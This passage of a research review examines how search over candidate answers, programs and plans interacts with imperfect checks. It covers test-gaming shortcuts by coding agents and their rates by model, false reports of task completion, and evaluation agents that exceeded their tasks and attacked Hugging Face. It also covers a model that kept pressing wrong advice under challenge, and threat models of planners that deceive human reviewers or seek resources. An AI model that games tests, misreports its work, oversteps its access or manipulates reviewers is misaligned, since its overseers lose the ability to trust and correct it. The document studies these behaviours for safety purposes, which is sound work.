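| AIME 2024, 15 questions | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH, 500 questions | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math, 200 questions | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning, 140 questions | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one question from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 124 of the 200 answers gave the same wrong result and only one was right. The right answer passed 98 per cent of its checks, compared with 36 per cent for the most common wrong result and 76 per cent for the best-scoring wrong result. Choosing the most common result would have failed on this question however many answers the model wrote. Across the four tests, raising the number of answers from 200 to 1,000 barely improved that method.

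Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions for which the model had produced at least one right answer, it picked a right one more often as the pool grew. They had expected a larger pool to make checking harder, since it contains more wrong answers that could pass by luck. They attribute the result to larger pools also containing better-written right answers, which are easier to confirm. In the theory of beam search, by contrast, the pool has only one right candidate, so enlarging it adds only wrong candidates that could pass by luck.

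The evidence comes from single runs, and the AIME result is based on 15 questions. On the 44 Olympiad questions in LiveBench Math, checking got one fewer question right than taking the most common answer. The full procedure would cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time, although discarding weak answers early would reduce this to about $200. At least one of the 200 answers was right for 11 of the 15 AIME questions, but the procedure chose a right answer for only eight.

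## Coding agents on long tasks

Coding agents write a program, run it, read the error messages and revise it, sometimes for hours. Developers can score this work more reliably than most language-model output, because they can write tests that run the program and compare its results with the correct ones. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, so a faulty program can pass them, whereas an exact proof checker accepts only valid proofs. For example, a sorting function that crashes on an empty list can pass every test that uses a non-empty list. An agent that revises its program until all the tests pass will leave the errors they miss. If the program is large, people may not have time to find those errors by reading the code.

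### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests overrate an agent's work. Its 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check the features in combination. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

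The *gap* is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. The visible score guides the agent, and the hidden score is a better but still incomplete measure of the program's true value.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. In one database run, the agent passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because it had written separate code for each feature and the pieces could not share information. Zhao and colleagues found that failures of this kind were far more common than deliberate exploits.

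Calling the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking is too broad, because honest but imperfect work also produces a gap. Suppose a programmer gets every feature right on its own, and any two features work together 95 per cent of the time. A hidden test that combines four features depends on six pairs, so if pairs fail independently, the program passes about 74 per cent of the time. If the visible tests check features one at a time, the program passes all of them, and the gap is 26 points without any attempt to game the tests.

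A case study in the SpecBench paper supports this reading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The compiler was developed independently of SpecBench but still had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs almost perfectly but accepted many invalid ones, and the tests that guided its development had contained only valid programs. Agents working alone on the same task had a median gap of 55 points.

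### What code size measures

Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, while the largest gap on tasks over 25,000 lines was 100 points. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Code size is a proxy for task length. It does not measure search depth, because an agent can write a large program one small piece at a time without looking far ahead. Larger programs also differed in other ways that could widen the gap. For instance, they had about as many visible tests as smaller programs, and so fewer for their size.

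| Size of reference program | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

Agents on the largest tasks therefore had almost nine times as much code to write per visible test. Seven of the nine smallest tasks also used Python, while the largest used C or Go. The results are good evidence that a fixed number of simple tests measures program quality less well as programs grow, but they do not show that longer work by itself makes agents exploit their tests.

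Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, though even the strongest still had a gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Weaker and stronger models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests. This pattern makes sense if most of the gap comes from features that do not work together, since a better programmer makes fewer such mistakes. It is weaker evidence about deliberate exploits, which a better programmer might also find more easily.

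### More search on the same task

SpecBench also tests the effect of search more directly. At each search step, the agent writes or revises a complete version of the program. More steps strengthen the search because the agent tries more versions, but they do not make it predict further ahead.

The researchers compared three ways of organising steps. A tree search called AIDE builds on the version with the best visible score. A second method keeps revising one version and submits the last, and a third revises the same way but keeps the version with the best visible score. None was consistently safer than the others. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three. With OpenAI's Codex, tree search scored highest on the hidden tests, and keeping the best-scoring version produced the largest gap. With the open-source agent OpenCode, tree search produced the largest gap.

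More steps did not reliably close the gap either. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the most severe gaps often grew too. One run on the C compiler task shows how the gap can grow. The tree search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later produced and selected a fake that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This resembles the earlier numerical example, in which one plan in a thousand had a high score and a terrible true value. Here, however, the search had already found a better program and discarded it.

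An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, gives clearer numbers. Agents had 100 steps to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program alone, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole AI model that used the program. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. The researchers counted any visible gain without a real one as reward hacking, but some of these cases probably were not, because speeding up a component that takes 1 per cent of the training time can barely affect the total.

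The researchers also had the agents review their own past steps for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. This cut the rate of reward hacking from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics-processor tasks, but the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on ten algorithm-design problems.

Better tests also had mixed results. When the SpecBench team added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Extra tests help more when the agent missed a requirement it can meet than when it cannot write the required code.

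### Deliberate shortcuts

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberate shortcuts on even longer tasks. Its 20 tasks include building a workplace chat service and rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many computers, in another programming language. The researchers estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, and they gave the agents 2 to 10 hours. They tested 13 combinations of agent program and language model five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30 per cent of its runs.

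The researchers then used a language model to help them examine the record of every run and rate how suspicious it looked. Agents attempted a shortcut in 13.8 per cent of runs, and in 10.2 per cent of runs they submitted work that contained one. They attempted at least one shortcut on 15 of the 20 tasks. The hidden checks caught all 132 submitted shortcuts, so none earned any reward.

This is a success for the checks, but it covers only the shortcuts that the researchers identified. A shortcut that fooled both the checks and the later review would count as an honest success, so the reported rates are lower bounds. Before releasing the tasks, the team also asked agents to cheat on them and repaired 12 weaknesses found this way. Few ordinary test suites get this precaution.

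The attempted shortcuts used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as honest runs on the same task. Suppose honest work succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a shortcut uses a fifth as many tokens. The shortcut then earns more reward per token if it works more than 6 per cent of the time, so it would still be the better choice if checks caught nine shortcuts in ten. The agents in this experiment were not penalised for using tokens, but a search with a fixed token budget could try five shortcuts with the tokens needed for one honest attempt. Checks have to be very reliable to remove that advantage, which is one reason some researchers instead try to block multi-step reward hacking in training.

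On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts in 26 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Long tasks give agents time to look for shortcuts, but whether they do so depends strongly on the model's tendencies.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went far beyond their assigned tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other. It also found that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

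### Does longer deliberation make failures more purposeful?

Most failures on long coding tasks look much less purposeful. Desai and colleagues had a language model classify 526 failed runs on ten of their tasks. About 15 per cent involved reward hacking, while 42 per cent ended with code that did not work and 31 per cent ran out of time. In many long runs, the agent at times kept repeating exactly the same action, in one case 877 times in a row.

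Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this difference. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. The researchers define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

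Because incoherence is a share of the error, a model can make fewer mistakes than another and still be more incoherent. On a question with two options, with error measured as squared distance from the right answer, a model that is correct 10 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 10 per cent, because it makes the same mistake nearly every time. One that is correct 90 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 90 per cent, because its average answer is nearly right and its mistakes depart from that average. The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a related formula based on probabilities, and the researchers found similar patterns with squared error.

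The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being switched off. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

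Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared the longer and shorter halves of repeated attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

When the researchers instead increased the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the cause of its inconsistency. Reasoning length is also only a rough measure of search, because a model can spend thousands of words comparing plans, checking one calculation or repeating itself.

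Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

### Objections to the measure

The study's name for its measure caused much of the dispute. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM points out that, by the study's definition, a model with a tiny error can be extremely incoherent and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. The measure also combines two sources of bias. A model might fail a software test every time because it has the wrong aim or because it cannot write the code, and only the first would indicate misalignment. RobertM considers the results on model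 size too mixed, and the models too small, to support conclusions about superintelligent systems.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it. But he defended the central argument. If a model's errors are mostly variance, he expects any unwanted goal it pursues to change between runs and over time, which he considers much better than facing a consistent opponent. He also trusts trends measured in small systems more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

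The experiments support the first half of that expectation better than the second. They compare separate runs of a model and do not test whether it keeps the same aim within a run. Ten agents could each follow a different harmful plan from start to finish and still count as incoherent. Another co-author accepted this distinction in reply to RobertM and suggested a name like "cross-sample error-consistency" for the measure.

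*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two answers, while a longer one could justify several. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. If that were the whole explanation, larger reasoning budgets should also have increased incoherence, and they generally did not. But the larger budgets may also have given the models more chances to correct their mistakes, so the experiment does not rule this explanation out.

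### Whether incoherence lowers the risk

Incoherence lowers the risk of harm that requires many separate runs to pursue the same unwanted aim. A scheme that needs a hundred agents to make compatible choices without communicating is less likely to succeed if each agent fails in a different way. Incoherence does much less to prevent harm that takes only one mistake. If an agent randomly deletes important data in one run out of 1,000, then 10,000 runs will produce about ten such accidents, and nobody can predict in which runs they will happen. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents.

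*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that these accidents are the more pressing danger, because companies are already giving important work to unreliable agents. The author suspects that most incoherent failures happen when an agent loses track of something it read earlier, such as a safety instruction. If so, repeating the information just before a risky decision should prevent most of these failures. Testing this would distinguish agents that forget a constraint from agents that disregard it, but nobody has yet reported a result.

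Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce when people can repeat the work. With o4-mini, averaging several answers to each science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If 80 per cent of the error is variance, averaging 16 answers removes three-quarters of the total error, and 80 per cent of what remains is bias. This works for questions, but averaging cannot correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

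The study also left out the kind of failure that SpecBench measures. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear success criteria and believe that none of them significantly rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where the training objective is wrong, this error will come to dominate as models improve, because capable models will consistently achieve what the objective rewards. They therefore conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

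Search can produce such consistent failures even from a model that behaves inconsistently. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in one run out of ten, and the shortcut scores higher on the tests than honest work. If a developer generates 20 programs and keeps the one with the best score, that program will contain a shortcut 88 per cent of the time. Averaging across runs would give the shortcut little weight, but picking the best score keeps a shortcut whenever one appears.

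## Machines that recommend plans for people to approve

A developer can run a program's tests before anyone relies on it, but nobody can run a ten-year medical research plan in advance, so a person has to read it and judge whether it would work and what harm it might do. This judgement is an imperfect safeguard against harmful plans, even if an AI system only writes plans and people decide whether to carry them out. A reader's approval is also a score, and a search for plans that score well can find harmful ones that the reader would approve by mistake.

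### A machine asked to cure cancer

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Arnold, 2022) paraphrases a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Developers build an *oracle*, a system that answers questions but takes no actions. They do what they can to make it honest and its reasoning readable. Then they ask it for a plan to cure cancer.

Wentworth was explaining an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar machine with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in September 2021. Ngo suggested that a planner might be safer if it only wrote its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select those plans. He said that if a system designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory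 itself or a person reads them and retypes them into an email. Having a person read the sequences provides no protection if that person cannot tell what they would do.

### The argument from the space of plans

Put together from the two conversations, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most possible plans for a very hard goal fail. A plan that works has to be powerful, which means steering many events towards one result.
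2. Money, computers, influence and other resources help with almost any goal, so most plans that work acquire them.
3. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values. "Acquire resources" is a simple instruction, whereas a plan that also respects everything people care about must meet many more conditions.
4. A search for a plan that is likely to work will therefore mostly find harmful ones, even if nothing in the system wants to do harm.
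5. People who read the plans cannot reliably pick out the safe ones.

The weakest step is from the third premise to the fourth, because the number of harmful plans does not determine how often a system produces one. Language models rarely write gibberish, even though nearly all strings of a thousand letters are gibberish. A system trained on human writing might mostly propose the kinds of plans people propose, such as clinical trials and research grants.

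The obvious answer is that such plans have not yet cured cancer, so a system that keeps only plans likely to succeed will favour any unusual kind that works better. Suppose a share h of its proposals seize resources in harmful ways. If these succeed with probability a, and ordinary plans with probability b, the harmful share of the successful plans is

ha / [ha + (1 − h)b].

In the table, one proposal in a thousand is harmful and harmful plans succeed 10 per cent of the time.

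| Chance that an ordinary plan succeeds | Harmful share of successful plans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

The argument therefore holds only if harmful plans work far better than ordinary ones for the task. This is plausible for taking over a country but much less clear for curing cancer, because researchers can get money and laboratories legally, and a plan to seize them gives people a reason to stop it. Ngo made a related objection in the comments on Arnold's post, where he applied the same argument to chess and other tasks.

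In the earlier conversation, Ngo suggested keeping a planner's skills narrow by training it to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He compared a planner that cannot manipulate people to a driving system that can handle red cars but not blue ones. He argued that someone could build such a system in principle, but that the first one training produces will probably handle both colours.

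Ngo proposed comparing how much reward a system that recommends plans gains from modelling people with how much it gains from becoming a better engineer. Yudkowsky objected that humans never gained an evolutionary advantage from building nuclear power stations, yet could build them using abilities that evolution did favour. Ngo's test is still useful for a machine whose plans need approval, because if developers train it on the verdicts of the people who read its plans, modelling those people earns reward directly.

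Ngo also thought that a short, high-level plan would leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in how hard the plan was to find, and that people would not need the machine for plans that were easy to find. His answer leaves out plans that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, "Test this compound on this tumour" could be a brilliant one-line suggestion, and researchers could put the compound through ordinary safety trials without trusting the system that proposed it.

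### What a filter can do

Arnold argues that a researcher reviewing a machine's plans may not be able to tell which ones are harmful, and would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. He is answering an imagined optimist who would simply read the plans and refuse the harmful ones. Wentworth adds that people tend to imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half reasonable.

The share of approved plans that are harmful depends heavily on the proportion of proposals that are good. Suppose every proposal is either good or harmful, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and mistakenly approve 1 per cent of the harmful ones. If half of the proposals are good, 1 per cent of the approved plans are harmful. If one proposal in a thousand is good, equally careful reviewers will approve a set of plans of which 92 per cent are harmful.

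In both cases, the filter still improves the odds that a plan is good, as it does whenever good plans pass more often than harmful ones. Every harmful plan that survives looks reasonable to the reviewers, but the filter removes some harmful plans, so the claim that filtering for reasonable-looking plans selects for deceptive ones is only partly right.

Training the system on the reviewers' verdicts is riskier, because it changes which plans the system writes. Suppose half of the proposals are still good, but the harmful ones now pass 50 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The harmful share of approved plans rises from 1 to 36 per cent. Training could also teach the system to write better plans. Which effect is larger depends on whether good plans or convincing bad ones are easier to produce. Arnold says it is not obvious whether such training makes the problem better or worse.

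Yudkowsky argued that a system selected for getting people to press "approve" is still searching for actions that lead to an outcome, which is now the approval. Removing deceptive thoughts from the system might not stop it from deceiving people. According to a short summary posted under *Deep Deceptiveness*, whether deceiving people would advance a system's objectives is a fact about the world. A system that is good at using such facts can arrive at deception through steps that each look innocent, so a monitor that checks each step separately could miss it.

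### Searching for the highest grade

The argument from the space of plans assumes that harmful plans are common among those that work. The argument in Turner and Baker's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) requires only that a few bad plans receive extremely high grades. Their system has an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which evaluates them. The grader could be a person, a network or the actor's own prediction of what a person would say. If the actor aims only for a high grade and searches every possible plan, it will find one that fools the grader.

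Turner explains the difference between pursuing a goal and pursuing a grade with two imaginary children. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. They behave alike at first. As the second child grows cleverer, he finds ways to earn a high evaluation that have nothing to do with work. Turner objects to building a system like the second child, but not to using grades during training.

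The number of possible plans makes a perfect grader hard to build. If a writer has ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible plans of 300 words. Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, expects a clever actor to find seriously misleading plans even if it can write only three paragraphs. He is about 95 per cent confident that developers would not train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor. He thinks the problem should be mild when the set of possible actions is very small.

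No real system can search every plan, so the argument depends on how much of the space of possible plans a practical search covers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in the comments on Turner's post that a grader only has to be good enough that the particular actor it is grading cannot exploit its errors. As in the example with one flawed plan in a thousand, an error matters only if the search finds the misjudged plan and that plan outscores the best honest one.

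A plan that fools the grader need not be dangerous. A commenter on Turner and Baker's post argued that a plan's ability to manipulate a grader inside the agent's head seems unrelated to whether the plan involves dangerous actions. A string of nonsense that got the top grade would be a bad plan, but it wouldn't harm anyone. The search would favour harmful plans only if something linked high grades to harmful actions. This could happen if seizing resources makes a plan more likely to succeed and the grader fails to detect the harm to other people.

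### An agent that foresees the problem

Charles Foster, commenting on the same post, imagined the agent's decision as a running computer program. The program predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan, but not what would happen if it chose plans by this method. A sensible agent would predict both. It would expect an exhaustive search for the top grade to return a plan that its own grader wrongly rates highly, so it would search differently.

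This reply works only for an agent that wants something other than high grades. Shah points out that an agent that wants only high grades has no reason to consider the grader mistaken, and succeeds if it finds a plan that fools the grader. An agent that wants to cure cancer and uses grades as estimates has a reason to be careful, but it can't tell which grades are wrong just from knowing that some are. In the earlier example, working out how many plans to compare required knowing how common flawed plans were.

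Many planners also have no way to change how they search. Best-of-N selection always returns the highest-scoring answer, even if the language model that wrote the answers can describe the optimizer's curse. In *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* (2023), one contributor argues that most agents trained by reward contain something that works like a planning module, which will search for plans that exploit flaws in the agent's own value function.

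In the discussion of Turner and Baker's post, Wei Dai doubted that a limited search would be safe, because people consider few plans and still fall for scams and invent cults and harmful ideologies. Turner answered that he usually considers at most three plans, and that in most cases like those Dai described, other people have deliberately made the bad idea attractive. Dai replied that many harmful ideologies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. He also asked whether an AI system as capable as a whole society would need to search as much as a society does. If it would, comparing the system with one person choosing among three plans greatly understates the risk.

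Dai also mentioned charitable funders, who read many proposals from people who want their money. Funders respond by making their evaluation harder to fool, and nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed. Turner agreed that funders should guard against being fooled, because applicants already exist, but thought it unwise to build new applicants whose only aim is to get a high grade.

### Where a short list comes from

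In his comment on Turner's second post, Shah considers an agent that generates only two or three plans and chooses among them. He does not think this makes the agent safe in itself, because the plans are presumably not random and something must have selected them. He considers four possible reasons why they might be safe:

- The plans could resemble ones that people have tried before, so their effects are better known. Shah thinks this would help for a while, but people will eventually want new kinds of plan.
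- They could come from a safe subset of all plans. Someone would then have to say what that subset is and why the system stays within it.
- The system could generate them from good values. Its developers might have instilled slightly wrong values instead.
- Nothing may have selected them very strongly. Shah suspects that such a system would not be very capable.

The example with flawed plans shows that a reader can tell little about the risk from the number of plans listed. Three plans drawn at random have a 0.3 per cent chance of including a flawed one, but if each is the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts, the chance is about 95 per cent. Training can have a similar effect before the system writes any drafts, by making high-scoring kinds of plan more likely.

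Turner instead proposes an agent whose goal is the result itself. Shah replies that developers would still have to instil that goal by judging the agent's behaviour, and that their mistakes could become part of the goal. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for them, it may learn to value pictures. Foster, who defended Turner's position at length, eventually agreed that the advantage of such an agent is not obvious, though he still thought the approach more promising.

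If an agent seeks high grades, developers need to check which plans fool the grader. If it has its own goals, they need to check whether those goals are the intended ones, and a few sensible plans are weak evidence that they are.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

These arguments all assume that people can approve a plan that is not good. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, measured how often this happens with ordinary plans. In an interface they built called Planorama, 126 people answered 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions using plans written by language models. Each question had two plans. Users picked the one they expected to be more helpful, then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step. They had up to three minutes and either a calculator or a web search.

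The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. The researchers estimated how helpful each plan was from the speed and accuracy of the people who used it. To account for differences in skill between users, they used a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each task's difficulty together.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method picked the more helpful of the two plans. Choosing at random would score 50%.

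| How the plan was chosen | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Most users preferred it | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o preferred it | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| A reward model preferred it (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| It worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had preferred, so personal taste does not explain the result. Users tended to like short plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These and a few other surface features explained 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in their preferences, but at most 5 per cent of the variation in how helpful the plans were.

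One trivia question asked about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. Most users preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit". Searching for that phrase led several of them to *John Carter*, which was a flop. Only 67 per cent of the people who used this plan answered correctly, while everyone who used the other plan did. Some flaws appeared only when people carried out the plan, so reading it more carefully might not have revealed them.

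If approval and helpfulness both follow a normal curve with correlation ρ, they agree on a pair of plans with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The users' average agreement of about 54 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.12 between approval and helpfulness. At that correlation, picking the most approved of 100 plans would improve helpfulness by about 0.3 standard deviations, less than the 0.56 a perfect judge would gain by choosing between two plans.

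The true correlation is probably higher. Only about seven people tried each plan, so luck must have affected which plan in a pair counted as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have disagreed with some of those labels. Each subject also had only about 150 questions, which gives each percentage a standard error of about four points. The results are consistent with no relationship or a modest one.

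The reward models did worst when the plans were for an AI agent. They gave the higher score to the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 35 to 43 per cent of the time, so choosing the lower-scored plan would have been right more often. More search guided by such scores would tend to make the agent's plans worse.

Balepur and colleagues checked that every plan was harmless before showing it to users, so their study is evidence that people approve unhelpful plans, but it does not measure whether they would approve harmful ones. Noticing that a plan would hurt someone may also be easier than deciding which of two reasonable plans is faster.

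### When the reader asks questions

Someone who is unsure about a plan can ask the system to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this with GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in the model's replies.

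The model defended its answers more strongly as the consultants challenged them harder. It first added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant kept challenging it, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, appeals to partnership and claims about its own credibility. According to Walsh, the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong.

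*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh's 72 are those who tried to validate the model's answers, so they may be among the 244.

Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, criticises the study for testing a model from 2023 and doubts that the business problem has a correct answer. He also thinks that a model that defends its answer when asked to validate it is doing what its designers intended. These are reasonable objections. A person who believes their analysis is right would also add evidence when challenged, and this can look like a sales pitch. Cases in which the model was clearly wrong are more informative, but Walsh does not say how many there were or how often the consultants gave in.

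Even so, the study identifies a weakness in asking a system to check its own plan. Every question gives the system another chance to persuade the reader, and its answers may add no independent evidence. The study recommends checking facts outside the conversation and having separate AI judges criticise the output.

### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a proposal to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

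This can mislead. Suppose a plan contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. In each round, reviewers find 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, and the system corrects every error they find.

| Round of review | Errors in the plan | Errors found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 41 | 4.5 | 11% |

Each round of review improves the plan, so reviewing it is worthwhile. But between the first round and the third, the number of errors found falls by 91 per cent, while the number present falls by only 59 per cent. Reviewers who judge the plan by how few errors they still find will be far too confident in it.

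This is the milder version of the problem, because correcting the plan adds no new errors. If the system also learns which claims reviewers never check, it may make more of those claims. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which current models misreported or faked success on very hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. In 29 per cent of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed a task. Bowkis and colleagues think many such errors are easy to catch now, but expect this to change as the work becomes harder to verify.

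They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that human reviewers do not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Adding more AI reviewers may help less than it seems to, because systems with the same training are likely to miss the same errors.

Scientists usually correct their mistakes through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that correction may come too late for a mistaken safety assessment, because people could deploy a dangerous system before discovering the error. In a plan to cure cancer, researchers can stop after testing a drug on a few patients, but they cannot undo the release of a self-spreading treatment. Approval is safer when it covers one reversible step at a time, although a series of harmless-looking steps can still lead to a harmful result.

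### An experiment that would test the link

The claim that stronger search leads people to approve more harmful plans is an inference from separate pieces of evidence. None of these studies both varies how many plans a system searches and measures how persuasive and harmful the chosen plan is. Planorama compared two harmless plans per question, the BCG study recorded how one model argued, and Bowkis and colleagues offered an argument without an experiment. Research on reward-model overoptimization does vary the amount of search, but it mostly measures wrong or low-quality answers and uses a neural network in place of the human reader.

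To test how search depth affects harm, researchers could have a model write 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plans for the same task and select the one that a model of the reviewer rates highest. People would then approve or reject it, and the researchers would run every selected plan, including the rejected ones, in a simulation that records the damage. They would also need to run some random plans from each pool to learn how common harmful plans were before selection. If larger pools led to more approvals and less damage, the search would mostly be finding better plans. If approvals and damage both rose, it would be finding plans that persuade reviewers but cause harm.

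The experiment would have to be large. If one plan in a thousand is both harmful and highly persuasive, a study with 50 pools of ten plans would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no such plan, and researchers might conclude from it that human approval works well.

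## What changes between chess, mathematical proof and starting a company

The argument that a search for a cancer cure will mostly find harmful plans does not depend on any fact about cancer. Ngo pointed this out in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy.

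Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for chess and very likely failed for the poem. He guessed that it also failed for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function linked to the prime numbers. He was willing to accept it for the galaxy. He asked what makes the difference for the tasks in between, since most programs for any of them would have to search through actions and evaluate the consequences, as chess programs do.

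### Difficulty and contact with the world

One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and starting a company is hard and involves the world at every step. Ngo objected that this does not establish where danger begins, which might be with tasks half as tricky or only with tasks ten times as tricky.

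Another commenter conceded that nobody knows the threshold but thought some tasks are clearly above it. The commenter argued that a program could perhaps build a billion-dollar company just by trading shares, but one that has to sell a real product against established competitors must learn to outwit people, and might then realise that it could outwit its owners.

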